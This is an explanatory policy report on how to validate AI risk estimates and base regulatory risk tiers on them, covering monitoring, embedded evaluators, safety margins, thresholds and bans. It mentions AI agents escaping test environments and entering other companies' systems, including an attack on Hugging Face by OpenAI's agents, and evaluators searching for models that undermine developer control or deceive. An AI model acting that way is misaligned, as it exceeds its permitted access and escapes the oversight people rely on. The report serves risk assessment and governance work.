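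Analysts could also rank the nine scenarios by predicted change and compare that ranking with the actual one, ignoring the absolute numbers. The models predict the largest proportional rise for fraudulent messages to businesses and a fall for ransomware attacks on large firms. A general rise in crime or better record-keeping would affect this comparison less, but security companies would need to measure the change in all nine types of attack. With only nine scenarios, the correlation between the two rankings would have to be at least about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

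### Precursor events

A precursor event can reveal that a risk model is wrong long before a catastrophe does. In an invented example, an analyst estimates how often an AI agent escapes its test environment and causes a disaster:

| Event | Estimated probability | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes its test environment | | Once in 5 years |
| It enters another company's systems | 1 in 20 escapes | Once in 100 years |
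| It causes a disaster there | 1 in 100 entries | Once in 10,000 years |

If an agent enters another company's systems in the first year, that is strong evidence against the model, because the model gave that event only about a 1% chance. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was such an event, so an analyst who had published these numbers a year earlier would now have to revise them.

The revision would apply to the first two steps. One break-in provides little evidence of how often break-ins lead to disaster, which is usually the most uncertain number. If companies would notice and report precursors but none are reported, the early steps are probably not much more common than the model predicts. A catastrophe could also follow a different route.

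The US nuclear regulator has compared near misses and other precursors with risk models for decades. For AI, Jackson and colleagues find that such events are "not well documented". Analysts can learn from individual cases such as the Hugging Face attack, but cannot calculate a reliable rate of precursors from them.

### Sensitivity and stability

Some tests, such as sensitivity analysis, need no new data. The analyst changes one input at a time and recalculates the estimate. If a large change to an input barely affects the estimate, an error in that input matters less. If the estimate crosses a legal limit when the inputs change within their plausible ranges, the evidence does not settle whether the risk is acceptable.

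In a related analysis, SaferAI measured how much each of its four main inputs (attackers, attempts, success rate and damage) contributes to the uncertainty about the total. Murray and colleagues found that all four contributed similar amounts, so much better data on just one, such as the number of attackers, would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

Jackson and colleagues also propose checking whether the relative importance of the inputs remains stable when different experts provide the numbers. They suggest using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the factors that produced it. When a model multiplies its inputs, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. Suppose AI raises the number of attackers by 20%, attempts per attacker by 50% and the success rate by 80%:

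| Input | Multiplied by | Logarithm | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1.2 | 0.18 | 16% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.5 | 0.41 | 34% |
| Success rate | 1.8 | 0.59 | 50% |
| Total | 3.24 | 1.18 | 100% |

A defender has a good reason to concentrate on the success rate if it remains the largest factor when the analyst uses another group's estimates. But if the ranking of factors changes with every group, the model is a poor guide to priorities.

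Stable estimates can still be far from the truth. SaferAI checked its simulated experts by asking them to estimate uplift from two sets of hacking tests. Murray and colleagues found that the answers were within 3.6 percentage points of each other and concluded that the estimates were internally consistent. Simulated experts that always reported half the true uplift could have passed the same check.

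### Mathematical guarantees

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose replacing a one-off estimate with continuous monitoring. They define risk as expected harm. Their system observes an AI in use, predicts its next interaction with its surroundings, and updates its estimates when the prediction is wrong. It divides the risk among the AI's data, hardware and model, and adjusts how the AI uses them to keep the total within a "risk budget".

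Continuous monitoring helps with validation because it produces a steady supply of predictions that researchers can score. But a monitor can predict an AI's behaviour accurately without predicting harm accurately. It infers ratings from the AI's behaviour and never directly observes the amount of harm or the probability of a harmful outcome. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that someone still has to specify how these ratings correspond to harm and how much risk is acceptable.

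The same limitation applies to their mathematical guarantees, such as those on staying within the budget and on the rate of false alarms. Each guarantee depends on stated assumptions. A proof can show that a rating will stay below 0.5 if those assumptions are true, but not whether they are true or whether a rating of 0.5 corresponds to ten deaths or 10,000.

### How much validation is enough?

What would validate an estimate depends on the decision it will inform. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model may be good enough for one purpose but not another. Enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious assumptions and an upper limit on the risk, while choosing priorities may require only a lower limit or the direction of an effect.

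Ranking safeguards is easier than estimating the amount of risk, because errors that affect all the safeguards equally cancel out. But a company that has to prove its risk is below a legal limit needs that estimate.

The checklist below is a synthesis of the evidence on each kind of test. No regulator or standards body has adopted it.

| Test | Minimum for ranking safeguards | Minimum for showing that a risk is below a legal limit |
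|---|---|---|
| Written record | Scenarios, sources and assumptions | The same, plus a named organisation that checks whether they still hold |
| Expert review | At least one outside specialist for each scenario | Several specialists who write their own scenarios first, and planted errors to measure what they miss |
| Blind assessment | A second team puts the safeguards in the same order | Several teams agree to within the safety margin |
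| Calibration | Useful but not essential | Enough independent questions to detect an error that would change the decision |
| Backtests and predictions | Trials or past data support the direction of the main effects | Numerical predictions registered in advance, with failures published |
| Precursor events | No known event contradicts the ranking | A duty to report precursors, and an observed rate no higher than the model implies |
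| Sensitivity | The order stays the same under plausible changes to the inputs | The risk stays below the limit at the pessimistic end of the range |
| Different models | Most models give the same order | Models that do not share experts or data all put the risk below the limit |
| Missing scenarios | No obvious omission would reverse the order | An explicit allowance for harms that the model leaves out |

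Some of these requirements matter more than others. A company that can't run blind assessments might still rank two safeguards sensibly if one is clearly better under every plausible assumption. But a model that omits the most dangerous scenario is not enough to base a legal limit on, even if it passes most of the tests.

Validation also goes out of date. Jackson and colleagues report broad agreement at their workshop that analysts should update a risk model when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. A much more capable AI, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption would each be a reason to update. Analysts can notice such changes sooner if they record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, and compare these records with incident reports and usage data.

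SaferAI's cyber models meet some of the requirements for ranking safeguards. The researchers published their methods and many of their assumptions, and an outside specialist reviewed each baseline. But the researchers have not shown that a second team would rank the safeguards in the same order. The models do not meet the requirements for setting a legal limit, because the experts' estimates have no calibration record and the scenarios cover only part of the risk.

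## What research do risk tiers need, and what can they rest on until it is done?

A risk tier works only if assessors can tell which side of a threshold a model is on, and for severe harms they usually can't. Better estimates will require agreed definitions, more data, access to companies for outsiders, and repeated comparisons between teams, roughly in that order. In the meantime, regulators can base tiers mainly on what models can do, with wide safety margins, and ban a few things outright. Numerical risk estimates can help them decide where to set the thresholds, but are too uncertain to clear a model for release.

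### The order of the research

The six steps below are a synthesis of published proposals, and their order follows from what each step needs.

1. Units and scenarios. Researchers agree on what counts as a severe harm and write a common set of scenarios. Cybersecurity already has a public catalogue of attackers' actions, but Jackson and colleagues point out that biological and chemical misuse, manipulation and loss of control have no equivalent.
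2. Incident and usage data. Once people agree on what to count, they can record incidents in the same way. Developers' usage logs could supply some of the missing denominators, such as how often people try to misuse a model.
3. Access for independent assessors. Much of this data is inside the companies, along with their most capable models, so outsiders cannot check it unless the companies let them in.
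4. Shared risk models. Several groups build risk models from the same scenarios and data, and reuse common parts such as a standard sequence of attack steps.
5. Repeated exercises. Separate teams assess the same AI system, and the spread of their answers indicates how wide a safety margin has to be.
6. Acceptance criteria. A government decides how much risk is acceptable and how far below that limit an estimate must be.

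In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want the last step to come first, with a public authority fixing the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests a system so that developers cannot set it themselves. This is sensible, because a company that already knows its results could propose a limit that its model already meets. A government can start a public debate about acceptable risk now, but it can't choose the safety margin well until it knows how much competent teams disagree.

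The limit must also account for the number of developers. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting convened by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, stress that the risk society accepts is the total from all developers. If ten developers each release a model with a one in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the combined yearly chance is about one in 1,000.

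### Three research agendas

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of leading American AI companies and Chinese research institutes. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues published a list of open problems, and Jackson and colleagues published a workshop report.

| | Song and colleagues | Ziosi and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues |
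|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Technical research on AI safety | Risk management, from planning to mitigation | Risk models for severe misuse and some loss of control |
| Approach to risk estimates | More precise and repeatable measurement, better forecasts, secure facilities for audits | A map of unresolved problems, sorted by type | Tests designed for particular scenarios, several risk models compared, shared incident data |
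| Who does the work | Mainly researchers, with competitors sharing some results | The actors best placed to solve each problem | Developers, outside evaluators and governments, in separate roles |

All three consider AI risk measurement immature and see a role for people outside the companies. They disagree more about what is holding the field back. Song and colleagues emphasise measurement, and expect greater precision to reduce the need for large safety margins. Jackson and colleagues also list many technical questions, but conclude that the most urgent task is to set up institutions that can repeatedly build, check and revise risk models.

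Ziosi and colleagues sort problems into three kinds, which helps in deciding what work each one needs: those that lack a scientific consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it. More experiments would help with the first kind. A rule or an auditor would help more with the third, such as when a company knows how to record its assumptions but fails to.

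The agendas also make different assumptions about whether companies will share what they know. Song and colleagues argue that competitors can have a common interest in sharing safety information, as Boeing and Airbus do, because an accident hurts everyone. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that developers might suppress a dangerous scenario to avoid lawsuits or reputational damage. They suggested legal protection for people who report in good faith, and a neutral body to collect the reports. Their model was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

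Workshop participants also wanted to separate the people who build risk models from those who check them. Some thought that developers should produce at least the first version and that outside evaluators should challenge it using independent information. An organisation that advises a developer should not later audit that developer. One research priority is assigning evaluators at random, which would stop a company from picking a lenient one.

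Jackson and colleagues suggest tiered disclosure for some information, in which the public sees the main findings and trusted technical bodies see the details. This would limit what criminals could learn from a risk model, but most people could not check the numbers behind a tier, so the independence of those trusted bodies would matter even more.

### What access do independent assessors have?

Companies began giving outside assessors much closer access in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

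METR will publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may tell readers whether it considers a redaction justified.

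Redactions can still remove most of the important evidence from a report. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, which is much broader than the categories it had announced. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently, and the public cannot judge which reading is better.

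METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had fewer gaps of this kind. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject, since a company's methods for speeding up research are especially valuable to its competitors.

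OpenAI followed in November with a more limited arrangement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that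 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

Assessors who work inside a company can see problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the attack on Hugging Face, which arose long before outsiders usually test a model. Embedded assessors can also examine the company's procedures, for example to check whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

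These arrangements only partly meet the needs of risk estimation. Apollo Research and Transluce are studying different questions, so their reports will not show whether two teams would reach the same estimate from the same evidence. The companies also chose their assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

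Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. For example, a developer might claim that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts at misuse gets past its safeguards. Assessors with access to usage logs and the safeguards could test that claim, and the result would replace a guess in a risk model.

### What does uncertainty do to a tier?

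Suppose a regulator sets a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years for a model. A company's best estimate is one in 30,000 years, a third of the limit, but the 90% range extends by a factor of 30 in each direction, from one in 900,000 years to one in 1,000 years.

If the uncertainty is lognormal, the chance that the true risk is above the limit is:

```
Spread:              σ = ln(30) ÷ 1.645 = 2.07

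Chance above limit:  P(Z > ln(3) ÷ 2.07) = P(Z > 0.53) = 30%

Mean:                (1 ÷ 30,000) × e^(σ² ÷ 2) = 2.8 in 10,000
```

Here *Z* is a standard normal variable, and ln(3) appears because the limit is three times the best estimate (the median). There is a 30% chance that the model belongs in a higher tier. The mean is almost three times the limit, and about 94% of it comes from the possibility that the true risk is above the limit.

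The mean matters here because it is the overall chance of a catastrophe in the coming year, taking the company's uncertainty into account. A regulator who wants to limit that chance to one in 10,000 should reject this model, but would approve it if they looked only at the best estimate.

Narrower uncertainty would make the same best estimate much more useful:

| 90% range, in each direction | Chance that the true risk is above the limit | Mean risk per year | Best estimate needed to cut that chance to 5% |
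|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 5% | 0.4 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Factor of 10 | 22% | 0.9 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Factor of 30 | 30% | 2.8 in 10,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Factor of 100 | 35% | 17 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Adding more tiers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a middle tier covers risks from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, and the company's best estimate is near the centre of that tier. The chance that the true risk is in that tier is only 42%, and the chance that it belongs in a lower tier is 28%.

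This gives some support to the objection that numbers make a decision seem more authoritative than it is. Once a model is officially labeled "tier 2", officials and customers may forget that it more likely than not belonged in another tier. Replacing numbers with words such as "moderate" would not help, because words can hide the same uncertainty. A regulator could instead publish the probability of each tier beside the label.

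### How wide should a safety margin be?

Caputo and colleagues recommend matching the safety margin to the measurement error, with larger margins in higher tiers. The last column of the table shows how this could work. A company whose estimates are uncertain by a factor of 30 would need a best estimate of one in 300,000, which is 30 times below the limit. If it cut that uncertainty to a factor of three, one in 30,000 would be enough. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to invest in better measurement.

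Wide margins also hold back some safe models. Suppose a model's true risk is one in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, and the company's best estimates vary around the true value with the same factor of 30. The estimate will be too high to pass about 70% of the time. Holding back safe models this often may be acceptable when the possible harm is an epidemic, but it would be hard to justify when the company could quickly reverse the harm.

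A margin based on the company's own reported uncertainty would be easy to defeat. If the company reports a range of a factor of three when the real one is a factor of 30, it will pass with an apparent 5% chance of exceeding the limit when the real chance is 30%. The company may not be lying, since most experts give ranges that are too narrow. A regulator would do better to base the margin on the spread between independent teams' estimates, but that spread will also be too small if all the teams make the same mistake.

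### Risk hacking

A company that can choose how to calculate its risk can often choose its tier. It can do this risk hacking through what it counts and how it treats uncertainty. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a company could use the lower end of a range of risk estimates to avoid unnecessary regulation, while a cautious regulator would use the upper end.

In the example above, a company could truthfully report any of these figures:

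| Figure reported | Risk per year | Below the limit of 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the 90% range | 1 in 900,000 | Yes |
| Best estimate (median) | 1 in 30,000 | Yes |
| Mean | 1 in 3,500 | No |
| Upper end of the 90% range | 1 in 1,000 | No |

The danger is greatest where companies classify their own systems, as the EU's AI Act sometimes allows. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's guidelines. A regulator could ask for several estimates, as Gasiola and colleagues recommend, or, more simply, specify which figure will count before the assessment starts. A company could still leave out an unfavorable scenario under either rule, so outsiders would have to check the list of scenarios.

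### Compute and capability thresholds

The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor measure of risk, but a company knows it before the model exists. Caputo and colleagues propose using this figure, along with the training data and model design, to forecast the model's abilities and assign it a preliminary tier. The company can then protect the model against theft from the start of training, when no one can yet test it fully. The forecast will be less reliable for specialised biology models and for models that improve when they have more time to reason.

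A compute threshold is therefore best used as a filter for choosing which models to test. Suppose 200 models are above the threshold and ten of them are dangerous, while two dangerous models are below it. Testing only the models above the threshold would find ten of the twelve dangerous ones, but would also mean testing 190 harmless ones. Imposing the strictest safeguards on all 200 would be much harder to justify than testing them.

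Capability thresholds are more closely connected to harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on those thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to assess reliably.

Suppose a government wants to keep the chance of a major AI-assisted attack on the power grid below one in 10,000 a year. If it expects ten groups to make one attempt each that year, an attempt must have less than a one in 100,000 chance of success. If there could be anywhere from one to 100 groups, the limit could range from one in 10,000 to one in a million. Confirming even the one in 10,000 limit with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 simulated attacks with no successes.

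The government would probably choose a simpler test, such as whether the model can break into a much less protected network. Uncertainty about attackers would still affect where it set the threshold. The main advantage of this approach is that experts could argue about the threshold in public, before a company had a finished model and a launch date.

Its main weakness is that it gives little guidance on a model that has already crossed the threshold, as GPT-6.2 Astra has. The decision then depends on how well the safeguards work. Caputo and colleagues argue that if attackers can remove or bypass them, a sufficiently capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever safeguards the company adds.

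### The Oxford proposal for risk tiers

Caputo and colleagues suggest using a different kind of tier for each type of risk. Where quantitative estimates are possible, as they may be for cyberattacks, each tier would correspond to a certain probability of a certain amount of harm. Where the estimates would be too uncertain, tiers would be based on a scenario, with the complete scenario as the top tier and partial versions of the harm as the lower ones. Capability tiers would be used only as a last resort.

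In their illustration of a quantitative tier, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not, so estimates would have to be accurate enough to tell the two apart. Experts' estimates for a human-caused epidemic differ by far more than a factor of five, so an assessor could not reliably make that distinction for that risk.

Scenario tiers don't need exact probabilities, but they give a useful warning only if small harms come before large ones. Caputo and colleagues expect this for cyberattacks, since AI will probably exploit easy weaknesses in poorly protected systems first. The wave of attacks in autumn 2026, which mostly used familiar weaknesses, fits that expectation. A large epidemic might not follow a smaller one, and safeguards added after someone noticed it could be too late.

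The memo also describes two ways to connect tiers with safeguards. A company could have a "risk budget" and choose the cheapest combination of safeguards that brings its model into an acceptable tier, or a regulator could require certain safeguards regardless of cost. The risk budget is more flexible, but it requires knowing how much each safeguard reduces risk. In the one-in-10,000 example, a safeguard that removed 10% of the risk would lower the chance of exceeding the limit only from 30% to 28%. Until the estimates improve, fixed requirements are easier to defend for the most severe risks, especially requirements to protect models against theft.

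### Outright bans

A ban can remove the need to estimate probability. Jackson and colleagues compare proposals for "red lines" in AI with the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit a category of weapon instead of managing its risk. Aviation rules similarly forbid designs in which one failure could be catastrophic.

Some bans still require a judgement about probability. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the AI Act prohibits a system that exploits people's vulnerabilities only if it causes, or is "reasonably likely" to cause, significant harm. A company could dispute that likelihood just as it could dispute a risk estimate.

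For general-purpose AI, a ban is most practical when it covers a specific action that others can observe. For example, a regulator could forbid companies from publishing for download any model that can complete a certain attack without help. A ban on every model that "could contribute to a catastrophe" would be unworkable, because it would cover almost any capable model. Bans therefore suit a few extreme cases, and most decisions about models would still need another basis.

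### Can statistical certification help?

Levy and Perl propose a certificate that would give a maximum failure rate for an AI system. An authority first sets the acceptable rate and the range of conditions the certificate covers. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which must recognise pedestrians despite glare, scratches on the camera lens and electronic noise.

Software then takes a sample of images and makes many slightly altered copies of each. It records how strongly the AI favours the highest-scoring wrong answer, fits a normal curve to the results and uses it to calculate the chance of a mistake. The average chance over all the images, plus an allowance for sampling error, must be below the limit. Testers don't need to see inside the AI system.

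The sampling error is a serious obstacle when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. For an error no larger than *t* with 99% confidence, it requires this many images:

```
n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × t²)

t = 1 in 10,000:      230 million images
t = 1 in a billion:   2.3 billion billion images
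```

The second figure matches the limit that Levy and Perl borrow from aviation for their braking example. They acknowledge that the formula is very conservative and that the example is a proof of concept. In tests on small neural networks, the method came within 1% of the exact answer. That is impressive for a failure rate of 5%, but an error of one percentage point is 10 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

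The method is even harder to apply to language models. When researchers added typing errors to text, the results often did not fit the normal curve that the method requires. In one check, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. The method also excludes deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range, which criminals are likely to use. It might eventually certify one narrow part of an AI product, such as how consistently a filter handles misspelled requests. It cannot assign a tier to a whole general-purpose model, and Levy and Perl list governing these models as an open problem.

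### Are AI thresholds too lax?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones that tolerate more risk. They focus mainly on military uses of AI, which they want held to the same standards as other safety-critical systems. They also argue that the public should decide through democratic processes how much danger to human life is acceptable.

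Comparing risk thresholds across industries requires accounting for severity as well as probability. For a fleet that flies three million hours a year, aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour allows a 0.3% yearly chance of a given catastrophic fault. A limit of one in 10,000 a year for an AI catastrophe allows a probability 30 times lower. But if the fault would kill 200 people aboard an aircraft and the AI catastrophe would kill a million, the expected deaths are 0.6 a year for the fault and 100 a year for the AI model, making the AI limit more than 150 times laxer by that measure.

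The objection is stronger against present company frameworks, which state no maximum probability of severe harm. An aircraft manufacturer could not get a new design approved without such a limit. Still, copying aviation's number would achieve little while nobody can show whether a model meets it. Regulators could more usefully copy aviation's rule that the manufacturer has to prove its design is safe, along with its requirements that don't depend on a probability.

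### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide how much to do before the research is finished. Song and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. Early safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm.

Suppose the catastrophe in the earlier example would cost $1 trillion, and a safeguard that costs $100 million a year would halve its probability. The safeguard is worth only about $17 million a year at the best estimate of one in 30,000, but about $140 million a year at the mean of 2.8 in 10,000. A government that waits three years for better research saves $300 million but, at the mean probability, accepts about $420 million in extra expected losses.

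Waiting could still be the right choice if the research were likely to show that the safeguard doesn't work. The calculation also assumes that the government can introduce the safeguard later. That may be true for a model that runs on a company's own computers, since the company can change its filters or withdraw it. But once a company publishes a model for download, nobody can recall every copy. So the case for acting early is stronger before an irreversible release, and weaker for expensive safeguards that a company could add within days.

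Some early measures also produce the missing evidence. Song and colleagues recommend early risk assessment and better ways of making information available. A duty to report precursor events, for example, would be far less burdensome than halting a release, and a government could repeal it if the reports proved uninformative. The longer governments go without one, the fewer records analysts will have for calculating how often these events happen.
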